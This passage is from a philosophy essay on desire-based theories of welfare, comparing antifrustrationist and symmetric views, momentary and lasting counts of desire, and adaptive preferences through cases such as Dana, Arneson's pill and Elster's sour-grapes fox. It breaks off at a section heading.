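The daughter has also made a promise, which may bind her regardless of what happened to his desire. In Parfit's Venice example, which involves no promise, a man works for fifty years to save the city, and a flood destroys it after his death. Parfit asks whether the man's life went less well than we thought, since his work was in vain. He considers both answers defensible, but suspects that people who say no are assuming that nothing can be bad for us unless it affects our experience. Antifrustrationists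 can't assume that, because on their view a desire can be frustrated without anybody noticing.

Someone who thinks a desire counts only while a person has it can still explain our respect for the dead by its effects on the living. A commenter on the forum post *What We Owe the Past* suggests that societies probably work better if people can expect others to make some effort to carry out their wishes. This is a good reason to enforce wills, but it doesn't apply to a wish that only one person knows about and could quietly ignore.

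Bostrom, in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, develops a version of the lasting count in which past desires matter in proportion to how long people held them. In his example, Alice and Bob each live for two hours, and long after they die, someone has to paint a wall. Alice wanted it yellow for both hours. Bob wanted it blue for the first hour and green for the second. Bostrom divides their lives into one-minute stages and gives each stage's desire equal weight. Yellow gets 120 units and blue and green get 60 each, so the painter should choose yellow. Without this weighting, he argues, Bob would get more influence than Alice merely by being fickle. On the momentary count, the painter could use any colour, since Alice and Bob no longer want anything.

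Bostrom's proposal has an uncomfortable result when a wish changes late in life. A sailor called Simbad wants for most of his life to be buried at sea, then decides in his last week that he would rather lie next to his wife in the churchyard. Bostrom says the new wish may be better informed, or may express what Simbad had wanted all along, which was a fitting end to his life. But if no such explanation applies, Bostrom accepts that Simbad should be buried at sea, even though he no longer wanted that when he died.

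So our intuitions about the dead fit better with a rule that counts a person's last preference about a matter, even if she no longer has it. They don't support counting everything she ever wanted. If someone extinguished Dana's wish for the sea and put nothing in its place, the rule would still count that wish, because it was her last preference about where to live. If someone replaced it with a wish to stay inland, the new wish would count instead, and she would have no frustration left. The rule would therefore have the odd result of discouraging people from extinguishing a desire but not from swapping it for one that is easier to satisfy.

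Bostrom objects to any rule of this sort because "most recent" has no absolute meaning in physics. In special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the order of distant events, so you could sometimes escape an obligation by boarding a fast enough spaceship. This objection may matter to someone who wants a fundamental theory of value, but between people on the same planet the disagreements are tiny.

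### Losing a desire without changing one's mind

Parfit considers a more principled way to distinguish the desires of the dead from those that living people have given up. If you give up a desire because you no longer think its object worth wanting, it seems reasonable to ignore the desire from then on, since it depended on a judgment you now reject. A man who dies still wanting to save Venice also has a past desire, but he never changed his mind about it.

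If this distinction is right, it matters a great deal for editing desires. A drug or an operation could remove Dana's wish for the sea without giving her any reason to think living there is less worthwhile than she supposed. In that respect she would be more like the man who died than like someone who thought it over and decided to stay. But Parfit notes that people also lose many desires without dying or changing their minds. He lost interest in the stranger on the train and in being a poet just because other things came to occupy him. If those desires no longer count, a lost desire can't count merely because the person didn't change their mind.

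Perhaps it matters how a desire was lost. If somebody had secretly drugged the young Parfit to stop him wanting to be a poet, we would feel that he had lost something, even if he was later content. But we may be objecting to the drugging rather than to any remaining frustration. To rely on this reaction, an antifrustrationist has to show that it is about the old desire, which is not easy when that desire would count for nothing had it faded by itself.

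Dementia is the nearest familiar case, because it can take away what someone cared about without her reconsidering it. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (2014) casts doubt on the idea that past desires bear on well-being, using the case of Rupina, who has signed a directive refusing treatment for any potentially fatal condition if she develops Alzheimer's. She knows that some patients are happy and that her directive could shorten her life considerably. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks whether we should consult such a patient's former values even though we don't usually consult what people used to care about. Someone who sides with the contented patient is close to the momentary count, at least about her welfare, although one could also honour the directive out of respect for Rupina's right to decide.

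There is also a theoretical argument for counting desires a person no longer has. It seems arbitrary for a desire to matter less because it is in the past, and Parfit presses this point against people who think we should care equally about all parts of our lives. If I may ignore what I used to want because I don't want it now, the same reasoning seems to let me ignore what I will want in thirty years, since I don't want that now either.

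According to Sarch, Bykvist has a way of ignoring many past preferences without bias against the past. On his view, a preference about a particular time counts only if it has "inside support", meaning that the person also has a matching preference at that time. Heathwood's wish for rock and roll fails this test because at the party he wants something else. A young man's contempt for the comforts of middle age also fails if he will value them when he gets there. The test applies equally to every period of life, and a person's preferences during a period have authority over that period. Bykvist's reason is that we should respect the autonomy of "person-stages", his term for a person as she is at a given time.

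Sarch objects that this leaves out regret. Phillip Bricker describes a man who achieves every goal of his youth and then, in old age, looks back on it with disgust. Sarch thinks desire theorists should agree that the man is worse off for this, but his wish to have lived differently has no inside support, because he didn't have it when he was young.

A more immediate problem is that Bykvist's test would give the same result as the momentary count in Dana's case. Once someone has extinguished her wish for the sea, the older Dana has no preference about where she lives, so none of her preferences at that time support her younger self's hopes for it. The test was meant to let people change without being bound by their earlier preferences, and it applies in the same way whether the change came from reflection or surgery.

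### A wish not to be edited

Suppose that, besides her three earlier preferences, Dana wants nobody to edit them, with strength 4. Nobody has edited them so far, so this second-order preference is satisfied and her total frustration is still 5. The table shows what happens if someone edits them anyway.

| Intervention | Momentary count | Lasting count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Fulfil both frustrated preferences | 0 | 0 |
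| Extinguish both frustrated preferences | 4 | 9 |
| Extinguish the second-order preference, then both frustrated preferences | 0 | 9 |

Dana's second-order preference doesn't protect her on the momentary count, even if it is left intact. Extinguishing her two frustrated wishes removes 5 units of frustration and adds 4, a small improvement. If her second-order preference had a strength of 6, editing would be worse than doing nothing. In general, such a preference blocks the removal of frustrated desires only if it is stronger than all of them together, so the same wish to be left alone protects a contented person better than a miserable one.

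It can also make a larger edit worthwhile when a smaller one is not. If someone extinguished only Dana's wish for the sea, the total would rise from 5 to 6, because her wish for Portuguese would remain and the second-order preference would now be frustrated. Extinguishing the wish for Portuguese as well would reduce the total to 4, because the first edit would already have frustrated her single wish not to be edited at all, and the second would add no further frustration.

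The last row of the table corresponds to an argument of Zinke's. She raises the objection that changing what people want might frustrate more than it satisfies, because people often have strong preferences against interference. For example, she very much wants no neuroscientist to change her preference not to kill herself today. She replies that the highest-order preference should be changed first. If Ann wants nobody to interfere with her longing to be a pop star, that second-order preference should be removed first, so that removing the longing won't violate it. If a third-order preference protects the second-order one, the changes should start there, and if the series never ends, all the relevant preferences should be changed at once. Zinke grants that this would be demanding in practice, but she is asking which outcomes are good, not giving instructions.

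The reply works only on the momentary count. Dana wanted nobody to edit her other preferences, and somebody did. If that wish still counts after it is removed, the order of the edits doesn't matter, and both sequences leave a frustration of 9. Leaving her alone would have been better, and the difference equals the strength of that wish.

Zinke acknowledges a difficulty with preferences that refer to themselves. If Dana wants nobody to interfere with any of her preferences, including this one, there is no higher preference to remove first, and an editor can't remove this one without violating it. Zinke answers that other satisfactions might outweigh the violation. But if we count only the preferences Dana has at each moment, there may be nothing to outweigh. The removal isn't complete until she has lost the preference, and by then she has no preference for it to frustrate. At most, she is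 briefly frustrated while the editor is at work. The violation leaves something bad behind only if we count a preference that no longer exists.

So on the momentary count, a wish to stay unchanged can't protect anyone from a sufficiently thorough editor, however strong the wish is and whatever it refers to. An antifrustrationist who finds this unacceptable can switch to the lasting count, on which such a wish can protect people, but she then has to explain why Tom shouldn't keep the house for his sister's sake.

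She would also have to reconsider some changes that seem benign. When Ann's parents encourage her to paint, and she forgets about becoming a pop star, her old ambition remains frustrated on the lasting count, so they have not reduced her total. Bostrom's weighting by duration would help. If Ann started wanting at thirteen to be a star at twenty-five, and lost interest at fifteen, the ambition would count for two years instead of twelve. Her parents would have stopped the frustration from growing, though they couldn't cancel what had already accumulated. But an editor would then also have some reason to remove Dana's wishes early, before they gain more weight.

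### Hidden desires

Some philosophers think wishes to stay unchanged are much more common than thought experiments suggest. Yu's *Hidden Desires* discusses Dale Dorsey's example of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests, which she would pass, or swallow a pill that would make her want just as strongly to remain a pilot. A theory that only adds up satisfied desires seems to imply that both options are equally good for her, but surely she should take the tests.

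Yu's explanation is that Faith probably has desires that the story leaves out. People tend to want to keep the desires that make them who they are, as a lifelong Red Sox fan wants to go on caring whether the team wins. They are also uneasy about artificial changes to their minds. You would be at least somewhat concerned if you learned that a drug had caused your growing love of classical music, but you wouldn't mind if it came from spending time with friends who play. Most people also want their lives to be meaningful, and giving up a long effort at the last minute for no reason makes a life less meaningful. Faith can have these desires without thinking about them, as long as she is disposed to act and feel in the relevant ways.

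In Yu's numerical example, Faith's desire to be an astronaut has strength 5 and her hidden desire to keep it has strength 3. If she becomes an astronaut, both are satisfied and she scores 8. If she takes the pill, her new desire to be a pilot adds 5, but the frustrated hidden desire subtracts 3, leaving 2. A critic might imagine a stronger pill that also gives her a desire of strength 3 to lose her old ambition, which would raise her score to 5, still below 8. The two options would tie only if that extra desire had strength 6, and Yu accepts this result as a minor problem for the view.

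Antifrustrationists don't have to accept this conclusion. They give no credit for satisfied desires, so satisfying the extra desire can't offset any frustration. Every version of the pill leaves a frustration of 3, compared with none if Faith becomes an astronaut.

But in all of Yu's calculations, Faith still has the hidden desire after she takes the pill. A pill that removed it along with her ambition would leave her with no frustration, and on the momentary count an antifrustrationist would again be indifferent. A symmetric theorist would prefer the tests by 8 to 5, unless the pill also gave her a new satisfied desire of strength 3. Ruling out this more thorough pill requires counting Faith's hidden desire even after she no longer has it.

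Hidden desires also protect only the people who have them. Yu accepts this, and compares Faith without any hidden desires to a child who wants chocolate ice cream but could just as easily be brought to want vanilla. If the child has no wish to keep her taste for chocolate, it makes no difference which she gets. This is plausible for ice cream, but harder to accept for someone who has more important desires and no view about keeping them, as small children often do, or who wants to be rid of an ambition that other people would think worth having.

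Still, hidden desires explain much about ordinary cases, where nobody has the power to remove every relevant preference. A friend who talks Dana out of living by the sea is unlikely to also remove her general dislike of manipulation, so Dana will mind if she finds out what the friend did. The section on objectives and rules discusses how far AI designers can rely on such preferences about preference change.

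### Killing as the limit case

Painless killing ends all of a person's desires at once. On the momentary count, Dana's total frustration would be 0 if she died in her sleep and 5 if she lived. A symmetric theorist can use this count and still object that death deprives Dana of the satisfactions she would have had. An antifrustrationist who uses it can't make that objection, because she thinks those satisfactions are worth nothing. If only Dana's preferences count, the antifrustrationist has to regard Dana's death as an improvement. Her reasons against it would have to come from other people's preferences, such as those of Dana's daughter, or from something besides preferences.

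The lasting count still includes the desires Dana had before she died. Bostrom makes a similar point about someone killed while asleep. Even if we recognise only currently active desires, and a sleeper has none, he may earlier have wanted not to be killed, or looked forward to a skiing trip he will now never take. Suppose Dana's desire to go on living had strength 10, and leave aside her wish not to be edited. Killing her would leave a total frustration of 15, three times as much as doing nothing.

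This works only if her desire to live isn't conditional on her continuing to have it, and it doesn't rule out killing in every case. If the rest of her life would bring more than 10 units of new frustration, her death would still score better than her survival. But counting removed desires does block the manoeuvre that threatened Ben, because someone who talked him out of wanting to live and then let him starve would have frustrated the desire he had before the conversation.

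## Theories that give priority to the desires a person already has

The lasting count protects Ben's desire to live, but it also gives weight to wishes that people have happily outgrown. It might be better to give priority to the desires a person has when the question of changing them comes up. John Rawls considered the lack of such a priority a serious fault in desire-based theories. In a 1982 essay, he argued that if satisfaction is all that matters, people must be ready to adopt any new aims, and "to abandon attachments and loyalties", whenever this promises more satisfaction overall. He called such people "bare persons".

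Brian Barry, in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989), replied that this complaint depends on how we understand the value of satisfaction. Rawls would be right if the aim were for people to have as many satisfied desires as possible. Barry thought it more plausible that the good consists in satisfying the wants a person actually has. He mentioned a film in which an unsuccessful songwriter makes a pact with the Devil. The Devil puts him in the body of a rock star, and he takes over the star's career while somebody else takes over his old life and lives with his wife. The songwriter complains that he hasn't got what he bargained for. Barry agreed, because the songwriter had wanted everything to stay the same except that his own songs would be hits.

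Barry compared his position to a slogan from population ethics, that we should make people happy but needn't make happy people. Similarly, someone might be in favour of satisfying existing desires but neutral about creating new desires that would be satisfied.

### Proactive and reactive views

The reactive view holds that a person benefits only from satisfying desires she already has. A reactive theorist would say that a house by the sea would benefit Dana, but that losing interest in the sea would not. Proactive views, such as the symmetric view, hold that gaining new satisfied desires also benefits a person. Antifrustrationism agrees with the reactive view that implanting satisfied desires does not benefit her, but holds that extinguishing frustrated ones does.

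The proactive view explains why introducing a friend to a new hobby seems kind. It also treats desires that can be satisfied and desires that can't evenly. Giving someone a craving they can never satisfy surely harms them, so it is a little awkward to say that giving them one they can always satisfy makes no difference. The value of staying alive also seems to support the view. A newborn baby, a carefree teenager and someone whose heart has just been broken may want very little from the distant future. Decades of good life still seem very valuable for them, even though most of that life would satisfy desires they don't have yet.

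Parfit's addictive drug and Kate's wish for a red tree support the reactive view. Fitting your desires to the facts can also seem like cheating, as would making your beliefs true by rearranging the world to match them. Connie Rosati argues that what is good for a person has to suit her. Hypnosis or brain surgery could make someone care about almost anything, but Rosati wouldn't say that these new things suit the person, only that the person "has been made to fit them". The reactive view also appeals to followers of Hume, who think that reasoning about what to do starts from the desires we happen to have. If no standard outside those desires can determine what we should want, then the total amount of satisfaction can't either.

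### Arneson's pill and two further tests

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines being offered a pill. He is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove all these attachments and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. It is certain to increase his satisfaction over his lifetime.

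Suppose that without the pill Arneson would have satisfied desires with a total strength of 30 and frustrated desires with a total strength of 6, and that with the pill the totals would be 40 and 0. On the symmetric view, the pill raises his score from 24 to 40. For an antifrustrationist using the momentary count, it reduces his frustration from 6 to 0. If we consider only Arneson's preferences and not Sam's, both theories favour taking the pill. An antifrustrationist would rate a pill that left him with no desires just as highly.

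A theory that implies Arneson should refuse must still have sensible implications about new desires once they exist. Suppose a hypnotist makes Dana want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French poem. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, getting the book now seems to benefit her. A theory must account for this to pass what I will call the post-acquisition test. Suppose also that, the day before the hypnosis, Dana's cousin knows about the plan and can't prevent it, but could order the book so that it arrives in time. It seems that he would benefit Dana by ordering it, even though she doesn't want it yet. A theory must account for this to pass the bystander test. Antifrustrationism passes both, since in each case the book spares Dana a frustrated desire.

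### Excluding desires with the wrong cause

The simplest proposal is to ignore desires that were formed in the wrong way, such as by hypnosis or manipulative advertising. Arneson's new taste for television would then not count, and on the symmetric view the pill would take him from 24 to 0. Some philosophers would exclude adaptive preferences on similar grounds, as the next section discusses.

This proposal fails both tests, because it implies that a book Dana wants only because of hypnosis could never benefit her. Heathwood, in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, argues that artificially aroused desires give no good reason to abandon a theory that counts them. The proposal also doesn't answer Rawls. If Arneson could acquire the same tastes by a respectable route, such as spending time with new friends who have them, the theory would again imply that he should leave Sam for the extra satisfaction.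 And the proposal makes no difference to an antifrustrationist, who favours the pill only because it removes 6 units of frustration.

### Counting only actual or only present desires

Another proposal, actualism, judges every possible outcome by the desires the person actually has. If the hypnotist leaves Dana alone, she has no actual desire for the book, so hypnotising her and buying it would have done her no good. If he hypnotises her and buys it, the book benefits her but the hypnosis doesn't, because, judged by the desire she actually has, she would have been just as well off with the book and without the hypnosis. Actualism passes both tests, because the desire counts as long as Dana actually acquires it.

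However, this implies that Dana would have gained from a book she had no interest in. Eden Lin has pointed out that someone could even count as well off in an outcome where all the desires he had there were frustrated, provided that the outcome matched the desires he actually has. Arneson also can't use actualism to decide whether to take the pill, because it would make either choice right. If he refuses, his actual desires are about Sam and philosophy, whereas if he takes it, his actual desires from then on are for sermons and television.

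Something similar happens when a desire is removed. Actualism ranks removing Dana's wish for the sea below buying the house only if nobody removes the wish. If she keeps it, removing it would have achieved nothing, because she would still have been inland and she actually wants not to be. If the wish is removed, and a wish stops counting once it is gone, then she has no actual wish for the house to satisfy, so buying it would have been no better than removing the wish.

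We might instead count only the desires a person has now. Henry Sidgwick described a theory on which a person's future good is what he would now want if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of each course open to him. On this theory, the pill is bad for Arneson because he now wants a life with Sam. Dana now wants to live by the sea, so removing that desire can't be as good for her as the house. Heathwood (2024) observes in *From the Perspective of Prudence* that a theory like this can give priority to existing desires and still imply that it is always prudent to do what would be best for oneself.

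This protects Dana well until someone changes her. After that, her present desires no longer include the sea, so the theory implies that living inland is no worse for her. How well her life goes as a whole therefore depends on when we ask. The theory passes the post-acquisition test, but in its simple form it fails the bystander test, because Dana doesn't want the book on the day her cousin orders it. It also implies that a young woman who doesn't care about her old age would gain nothing by saving for it, even if she knows she will care later.

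Judging a change by the desires a person will have afterwards is no better. *The Desire Machine* gives the example of a choice between coming to want a trip to Mars and coming to want to take up woodworking. Woodworking seems the better thing to want because it is easier to get, but by that reasoning, the best things to want are those that are already the case.

The same paper considers allowing only changes that develop a person's existing desires coherently. This would rule out Arneson's pill, but it would also rule out the normal changes in desire that come with growing up, since hardly anyone's adult desires develop coherently from what she wanted at five. And because having no desires is perfectly coherent, requiring coherence would not rule out eliminating all of a person's desires. *The Desire Machine* instead recommends giving a satisfied desire more weight the more desirable its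 object is. Arneson's love for Sam would presumably outweigh his love of television. But desire theorists would have to accept a standard that is independent of what the person wants.

### Excluding desires that depend on the choice

Unlike her cousin, the hypnotist decides whether Dana will want the book. Perhaps, then, a person should disregard a desire only when making a choice that determines whether it exists. On this choice-relative view, the hypnotist can't claim to benefit Dana by making her want the book and then supplying it. Her cousin can benefit her by ordering it, and so can the hypnotist the next day, when she wants it whatever he does. The view passes both tests, and it implies that Arneson should ignore the tastes he would get from the pill.

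The drawback is that there is no longer a single answer to how well someone's life is going. A close friend who can influence what Dana wants and a stranger who can't might disagree about her welfare and both be right. Her cousin has no control over the hypnosis, so the new desire counts from his standpoint, and he should regard the hypnosis followed by the book as good for her. The hypnotist should think so too when he looks back.

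The problem gets worse if somebody slips the pill into Arneson's coffee. Arneson has no control over whether he acquires the new desires, so they count from his own standpoint, and if they are strong enough, he should welcome the prospect. But the person with the pill does have control, and so can't regard giving it to him as a benefit. This is a strange result for a view that is meant to respect Arneson's own perspective.

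The view also gives less reason against extinguishing desires than against implanting them. Someone who can remove Dana's wish for the sea determines whether she will have it next year, so for him next year's wish doesn't count. If nothing else counted, he would have no more reason to buy her the house than to remove the wish, or even to leave her wanting the house in vain. The wish she has today can count, because it exists whatever he does. But it favours buying the house over removing the wish only if it still counts after she has lost it, as it does on the lasting count.

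### Dorsey's view of prudential reasons

Dale Dorsey, who invented the story of Faith the pilot, gives existing desires priority in determining a person's reasons for action, but not her welfare. He says that each person has a prudential ordering, a ranked list of the things that would be good for her, which on a desire theory are the things she wants. She has a prudential reason, or reason of self-interest, to promote something on the list only if it is there regardless of what she is about to do. Faith therefore has a prudential reason to become an astronaut but none to take the pill, because remaining a pilot would get onto her list only if she took it.

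Dorsey's approach passes the two tests easily, since reasons can change with the circumstances. The hypnotist has no reason to make Dana want the book, but once he has done so, he has a reason to get it for her. The approach also favors fulfilling a desire over extinguishing it. Dana has a reason to get the house, but Dorsey thinks prudential reasons can't count for or against changing what is on her list.

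It is unclear how these reasons relate to welfare. In Dorsey's version of Arneson's case, a man can pursue his Olympic ambitions with mixed success, or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he could easily manage. Dorsey accepts that the pill might leave the man better off overall, but thinks it would be a terrible tragedy for him to be content with shuffleboard. The obvious explanation for why it would be a tragedy is that he would be worse off. If he would in fact be better off, it is hard to see why his self-interest should count against taking the pill.

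Yu objects that we sometimes have prudential reasons to change what we want. He gives the example of someone who wants to be a violinist but has no musical talent and would do much better as an engineer. Dorsey could answer that this person probably already wants to earn a living and to think well of himself, so his existing desires favour engineering. That answer is less convincing for another of Yu's examples, a man who badly wants to be taller. He can't grow, and it seems he would gain a lot by coming to want the height he has.

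Heathwood suspects that the story of Faith misleads us, because we may dislike mind-altering drugs, be impressed by how long she has wanted to be an astronaut, or think that going to space is a greater achievement. None of this applies to Riesen, who has to paint his house white or grey. He has never had a view about the colour before, and he will always be glad of whichever one he picks. He now prefers white, but would come to prefer grey if he thought about it for longer. As Heathwood reads Dorsey, Riesen should choose white now, because his preference for grey would depend on his decision to keep thinking. Yet it doesn't seem to matter whether he chooses white now or keeps thinking and chooses grey. Heathwood concludes that, as far as self-interest is concerned, changing your desires to fit the world is just as reasonable as changing the world to fit your desires.

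I am not sure a choice of paint can support such a general conclusion, because Riesen has nothing invested in white, whereas Arneson is invested in a marriage. But the case suggests that a desire doesn't deserve priority merely because it came first.

Heathwood's final example is harder to dismiss. Steven has severe depression and will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold. Either of two drugs would cure him, but Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather, and Drug W warm weather. At present he doesn't care about the weather, or about whether he will like it later. Clearly, he should take Drug C. On Dorsey's view, however, Steven's future liking for the cold can't count in favour of Drug C, because he will have it only if he takes that drug.

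An antifrustrationist has no trouble with this, because Drug W would leave Steven longing for warmth and Drug C would not. If we ignore every desire that depends on our choice, we ignore the frustrations we would create as well as the satisfactions.

### Preference-affecting views

Preference-affecting views can treat these frustrations and satisfactions differently. They treat preferences as person-affecting views in population ethics treat people, so it matters how well preferences are satisfied, not how many satisfied preferences there are. Some versions count only preferences that exist now, and others count only those that will exist whatever we choose. On an asymmetric version, creating a frustrated preference is bad but creating a satisfied one is not good, so Steven should take Drug C. Arneson should refuse the pill, because it would leave his existing attachments less satisfied and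 no amount of satisfaction from television could make up for that.

MichaelStJules, who writes about these views on internet forums, connects them with empathy. His sequence *Radical empathy* criticises most desire theories for giving weight to things we don't care about, and recommends focusing on what we care about instead of on the caring itself. Dana, for example, cares about living by the sea, not about how much frustration there is in her life.

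On such a view, getting the house is better for Dana than losing her wish for it, and losing the wish may be no better than keeping the wish. But removing a desire can still benefit someone, such as a smoker who wants to be rid of his craving, if it satisfies a preference he already has. Similarly, the pill would suit Arneson if he cared more about being satisfied than about Sam, his friends and philosophy put together, which would make him one of Rawls's bare persons.

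It is harder to say which of a person's desires we should respect when they are about to change anyway. Suppose Arneson is about to swallow the pill because he thinks it is a sweet, and a friend could warn him. If the friend goes by what Arneson wants now, he should warn him. But always going by present desires would mean ignoring even natural changes that we can foresee. If the friend goes by what Arneson will want if nobody interferes, he should keep quiet, because Arneson will soon want only television and the rest.

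A compromise would count the satisfaction of new desires but require it to outweigh the loss to existing desires by a certain margin. If the margin were 20, Arneson's gain of 16 on the symmetric view would be too small. But a strong enough pill would produce a gain above any fixed margin, and Arneson would then have to give up Sam.

### When changing a desire seems right

A theory that gives priority to existing desires should still allow that people can have good reason to change them. In Zinke's two benign examples, the teenage Ann has no chance of becoming a pop star, and the honeymoon couple have conflicting wishes. Zinke says we can treat malicious desires as conflicts too. For example, Cen's desire to torture a cat conflicts with the cat's preferences.

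Zinke uses the examples of Ann and the honeymoon couple to argue against the view that only satisfying people's given preferences has moral value. The examples are also a problem for a strict reactive view, on which replacing Ann's ambition with a love of painting does her no good in itself. A reactive theorist could say that Ann already wants to be admired, or to be good at something, and that painting will help her do so. This may well be true, but it doesn't seem necessary. Her parents would be right to encourage her even if painting served no desire she already had and she simply came to enjoy it.

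Zinke suggests a Preference Principle to distinguish such cases from the preference adjustment machine, though she offers it only as an illustration. Under this principle, we should first try to satisfy the preferences people actually have, and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. Arneson should therefore refuse the pill, since he can have the life he already wants, and Ann's parents may encourage her painting.

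The principle is unclear about which desires count as impossible to satisfy. Some could be satisfied only with a lot of money, and it is unclear whether we may change those instead. The principle also has an unpleasant implication if there is really no food for Ben. His desire to live is then impossible to satisfy, so we should try to make him want to die. Helping a dying man to accept his death may be kind, but few people would say that nothing bad is happening to him if he accepts it.

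Zinke has a more basic doubt about whether preference utilitarians can justify the principle. If only the amount of satisfaction matters, they have no reason to start from the preferences people actually have. The reasons that come to mind concern Ann's autonomy, her identity, or her being the author of her own preferences, and these have no natural place in preference utilitarianism.

An antifrustrationist is in a slightly better position because she can consistently prefer fulfilment as a tie-breaker. But even the slightest extra frustration caused by fulfilment would override this preference.

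Robert Goodin, in *Actual Preferences, Actual People* (1991), suggests that utilitarians could avoid the problem by thinking about people instead of wants. He says that maximizing want-satisfaction for its own sake treats wants as if they had moral claims of their own, apart from the people who have them. On his view, utilitarians should care about how those particular people's lives go, including whether they fulfil their projects.

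Goodin's approach naturally describes what is wrong with Arneson's pill, which would end his marriage and his work in philosophy in exchange for things he was never trying to achieve. It also explains why we feel differently about Ann, since giving up a hopeless ambition at fifteen is part of many good lives. Removing Dana's wish for the sea would leave a long project unfinished, even if she no longer minded. An antifrustrationist could agree only by giving up the idea that an outcome's value depends entirely on which preferences it contains and whether they are satisfied. However, Goodin's approach has less to offer people with few projects, such as small children, or adults who have learned not to hope for much.

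## Adaptive preferences, or desires that shrink to fit what is available

Adults who have learned not to hope for much may have few frustrated desires, even without drugs or hypnosis, because their desires have shrunk to fit what they can get. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person forms or drops it because their options are limited. The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of a hungry fox who sees ripe grapes on a high vine. The fox can't reach the grapes, so he declares them sour and no longer wants them.

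Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the standard for social choice if their circumstances have already shaped those wants. In the title chapter of *Sour Grapes*, he says that a utilitarian would see no loss of welfare in keeping the fox from the grapes, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he was convinced that he couldn't have them, so it is hard to use his preferences to justify keeping them from him.

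Richard Holton's preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* distinguishes two complaints. The first is that if people's preferences adapt completely to whatever happens, a utilitarian theory gives no guidance, because those preferences will be satisfied whatever we do. The second is that, intuitively, the fox would have been better off if someone had given him the grapes. A symmetric theorist can partly agree with the second complaint, since a fox who wants grapes and gets them has one more satisfied desire than a fox who has stopped wanting them. An antifrustrationist can't, because neither fox has a frustrated desire.

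As antifrustrationists understand frustration, the fox's is reduced only if his tastes change, not just his beliefs. In the usual version of the fable, he comes to believe falsely that the grapes are sour. If he still wants sweet grapes, his desire is as frustrated as before, because these grapes are sweet and he doesn't have them. But if his tastes have changed so that he wouldn't enjoy even the sweetest grapes, the frustration is gone.

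### Sour grapes and character planning

Elster did not object when someone sees that her options are limited and deliberately learns to want what she can have. He called this character planning, and Stoic and Buddhist training are the usual examples. The fox's desires change without any such plan, through a causal process that Elster says works "behind the back" of the fox and brings them into line with what he can get. Elster added that this process tends to make people give up more than they need to. He also said that it usually makes them think less of what is out of reach, whereas a planner learns to think better of what is within reach.

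It is hard to turn this contrast into a test. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that deliberate plans have causes too, so having a cause can't be what is wrong with the fox's change of heart. Lack of awareness can't be the problem either, since people become hungry or sleepy without deciding to. Elster also suggested that drives shape the fox's preferences, while second-order preferences shape a planner's. Colburn responds with Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes, and she unconsciously suppresses them. A second-order preference has shaped what she wants, yet she is hardly self-directed. That second-order preference may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers little to an independent-minded woman.

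Colburn proposes that an adaptation is bad if its explanation is covert, meaning that it could explain the adaptation only if the person didn't know about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people come out wanting some. They think they want it because it is delicious. Once they learn about the frames, they must either find another reason for wanting ice cream or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox can't go on thinking that the grapes are sour once he sees that his only reason is that he can't reach them. By contrast, a character planner knows why she is changing and can still continue.

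In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Luc Bovens (1992) looks at the preferences a person ends up with instead of how they came about. He argues that these preferences are coherent after character planning but not after sour grapes. The fox turns against these particular grapes without revising his general views about what makes fruit good, so his preferences no longer fit his reasons. A planner adjusts her reasons as well. Dana would fail Bovens's test if she stopped wanting a house by the sea but still thought that swimming and sea air were the best things about any home. She would pass if she also came to care less about swimming and more about living near her friends.

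The test works well for half-hearted adaptations, but it becomes easier to pass the more thoroughly someone adapts. A woman who has stopped wanting an education, and has also come to think that education is wasted on women, may have coherent preferences and so pass the test.

### People who stop wanting what they are denied

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum based a political objection on adaptation. If people who face lasting deprivation stop wanting what they are denied, their lack of frustration may result from injustice. Both favour the capability approach, which judges a society by what its members can do and be.

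*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) discusses an example of Sen's from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. Widows suffered more than widowers from malnutrition and related health problems. Yet only 2.5% of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of the widowers. A government that allocated health care according to these answers would have put the men first.

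The figures cover what people said about their health, not what they wanted, and a widow who called her health good may still have wished for more food. Nussbaum gives more relevant evidence in *Women and Human Development*. She describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme set out to make them more aware of their situation. Afterwards they protested to the local authorities and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum rejects preferences as a basis for political principles because we can't tell from them how far habit, fear and low expectations have shaped what people want.

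Suppose 100 women in such a village each want clean water with strength 5, so their total frustration is 500. The total falls to 0 if the government digs a well, but also if it does nothing and the women eventually stop wanting clean water. If a campaign then revives the desire, the total returns to 500 until somebody digs the well. An antifrustrationist who used the momentary count and considered only this desire would have to regard the women's resignation as an improvement and the campaign as a setback.

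She can reply that people want clean water mostly as a means to other things. A woman who has stopped hoping for a well still wants her children to be healthy, and a well would help satisfy that desire. This reply is good for water but less convincing for equal pay or a say in family decisions, which may matter to people partly for their own sake. If a woman has stopped caring about being treated as an equal, there may be no other frustrated desire that equal treatment would satisfy.

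Adaptation can also defeat the two remedies that seemed to help Dana. The lasting count still includes the wishes of women who once wanted a well and gave up, but their daughters may grow up never having wanted one. The daughters then have no desire for a well that the lasting count could include or that giving priority to existing desires could protect.

Measures of freedom face a similar difficulty. If an option adds more to a person's freedom the more she prefers it, she may seem to become freer by coming to prefer the options she already has. Some theorists therefore propose counting only reasonable preferences. Costella's *Adaptive Preferences, Self-expression and Preference-based Freedom Rankings* argues that this remedy is unnecessary, because a person's actual preferences still show whether an option makes her freedom more valuable for self-expression. But someone who becomes better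 able to express herself through the options she has may still be entitled to more options.

### Contentment that outsiders misread

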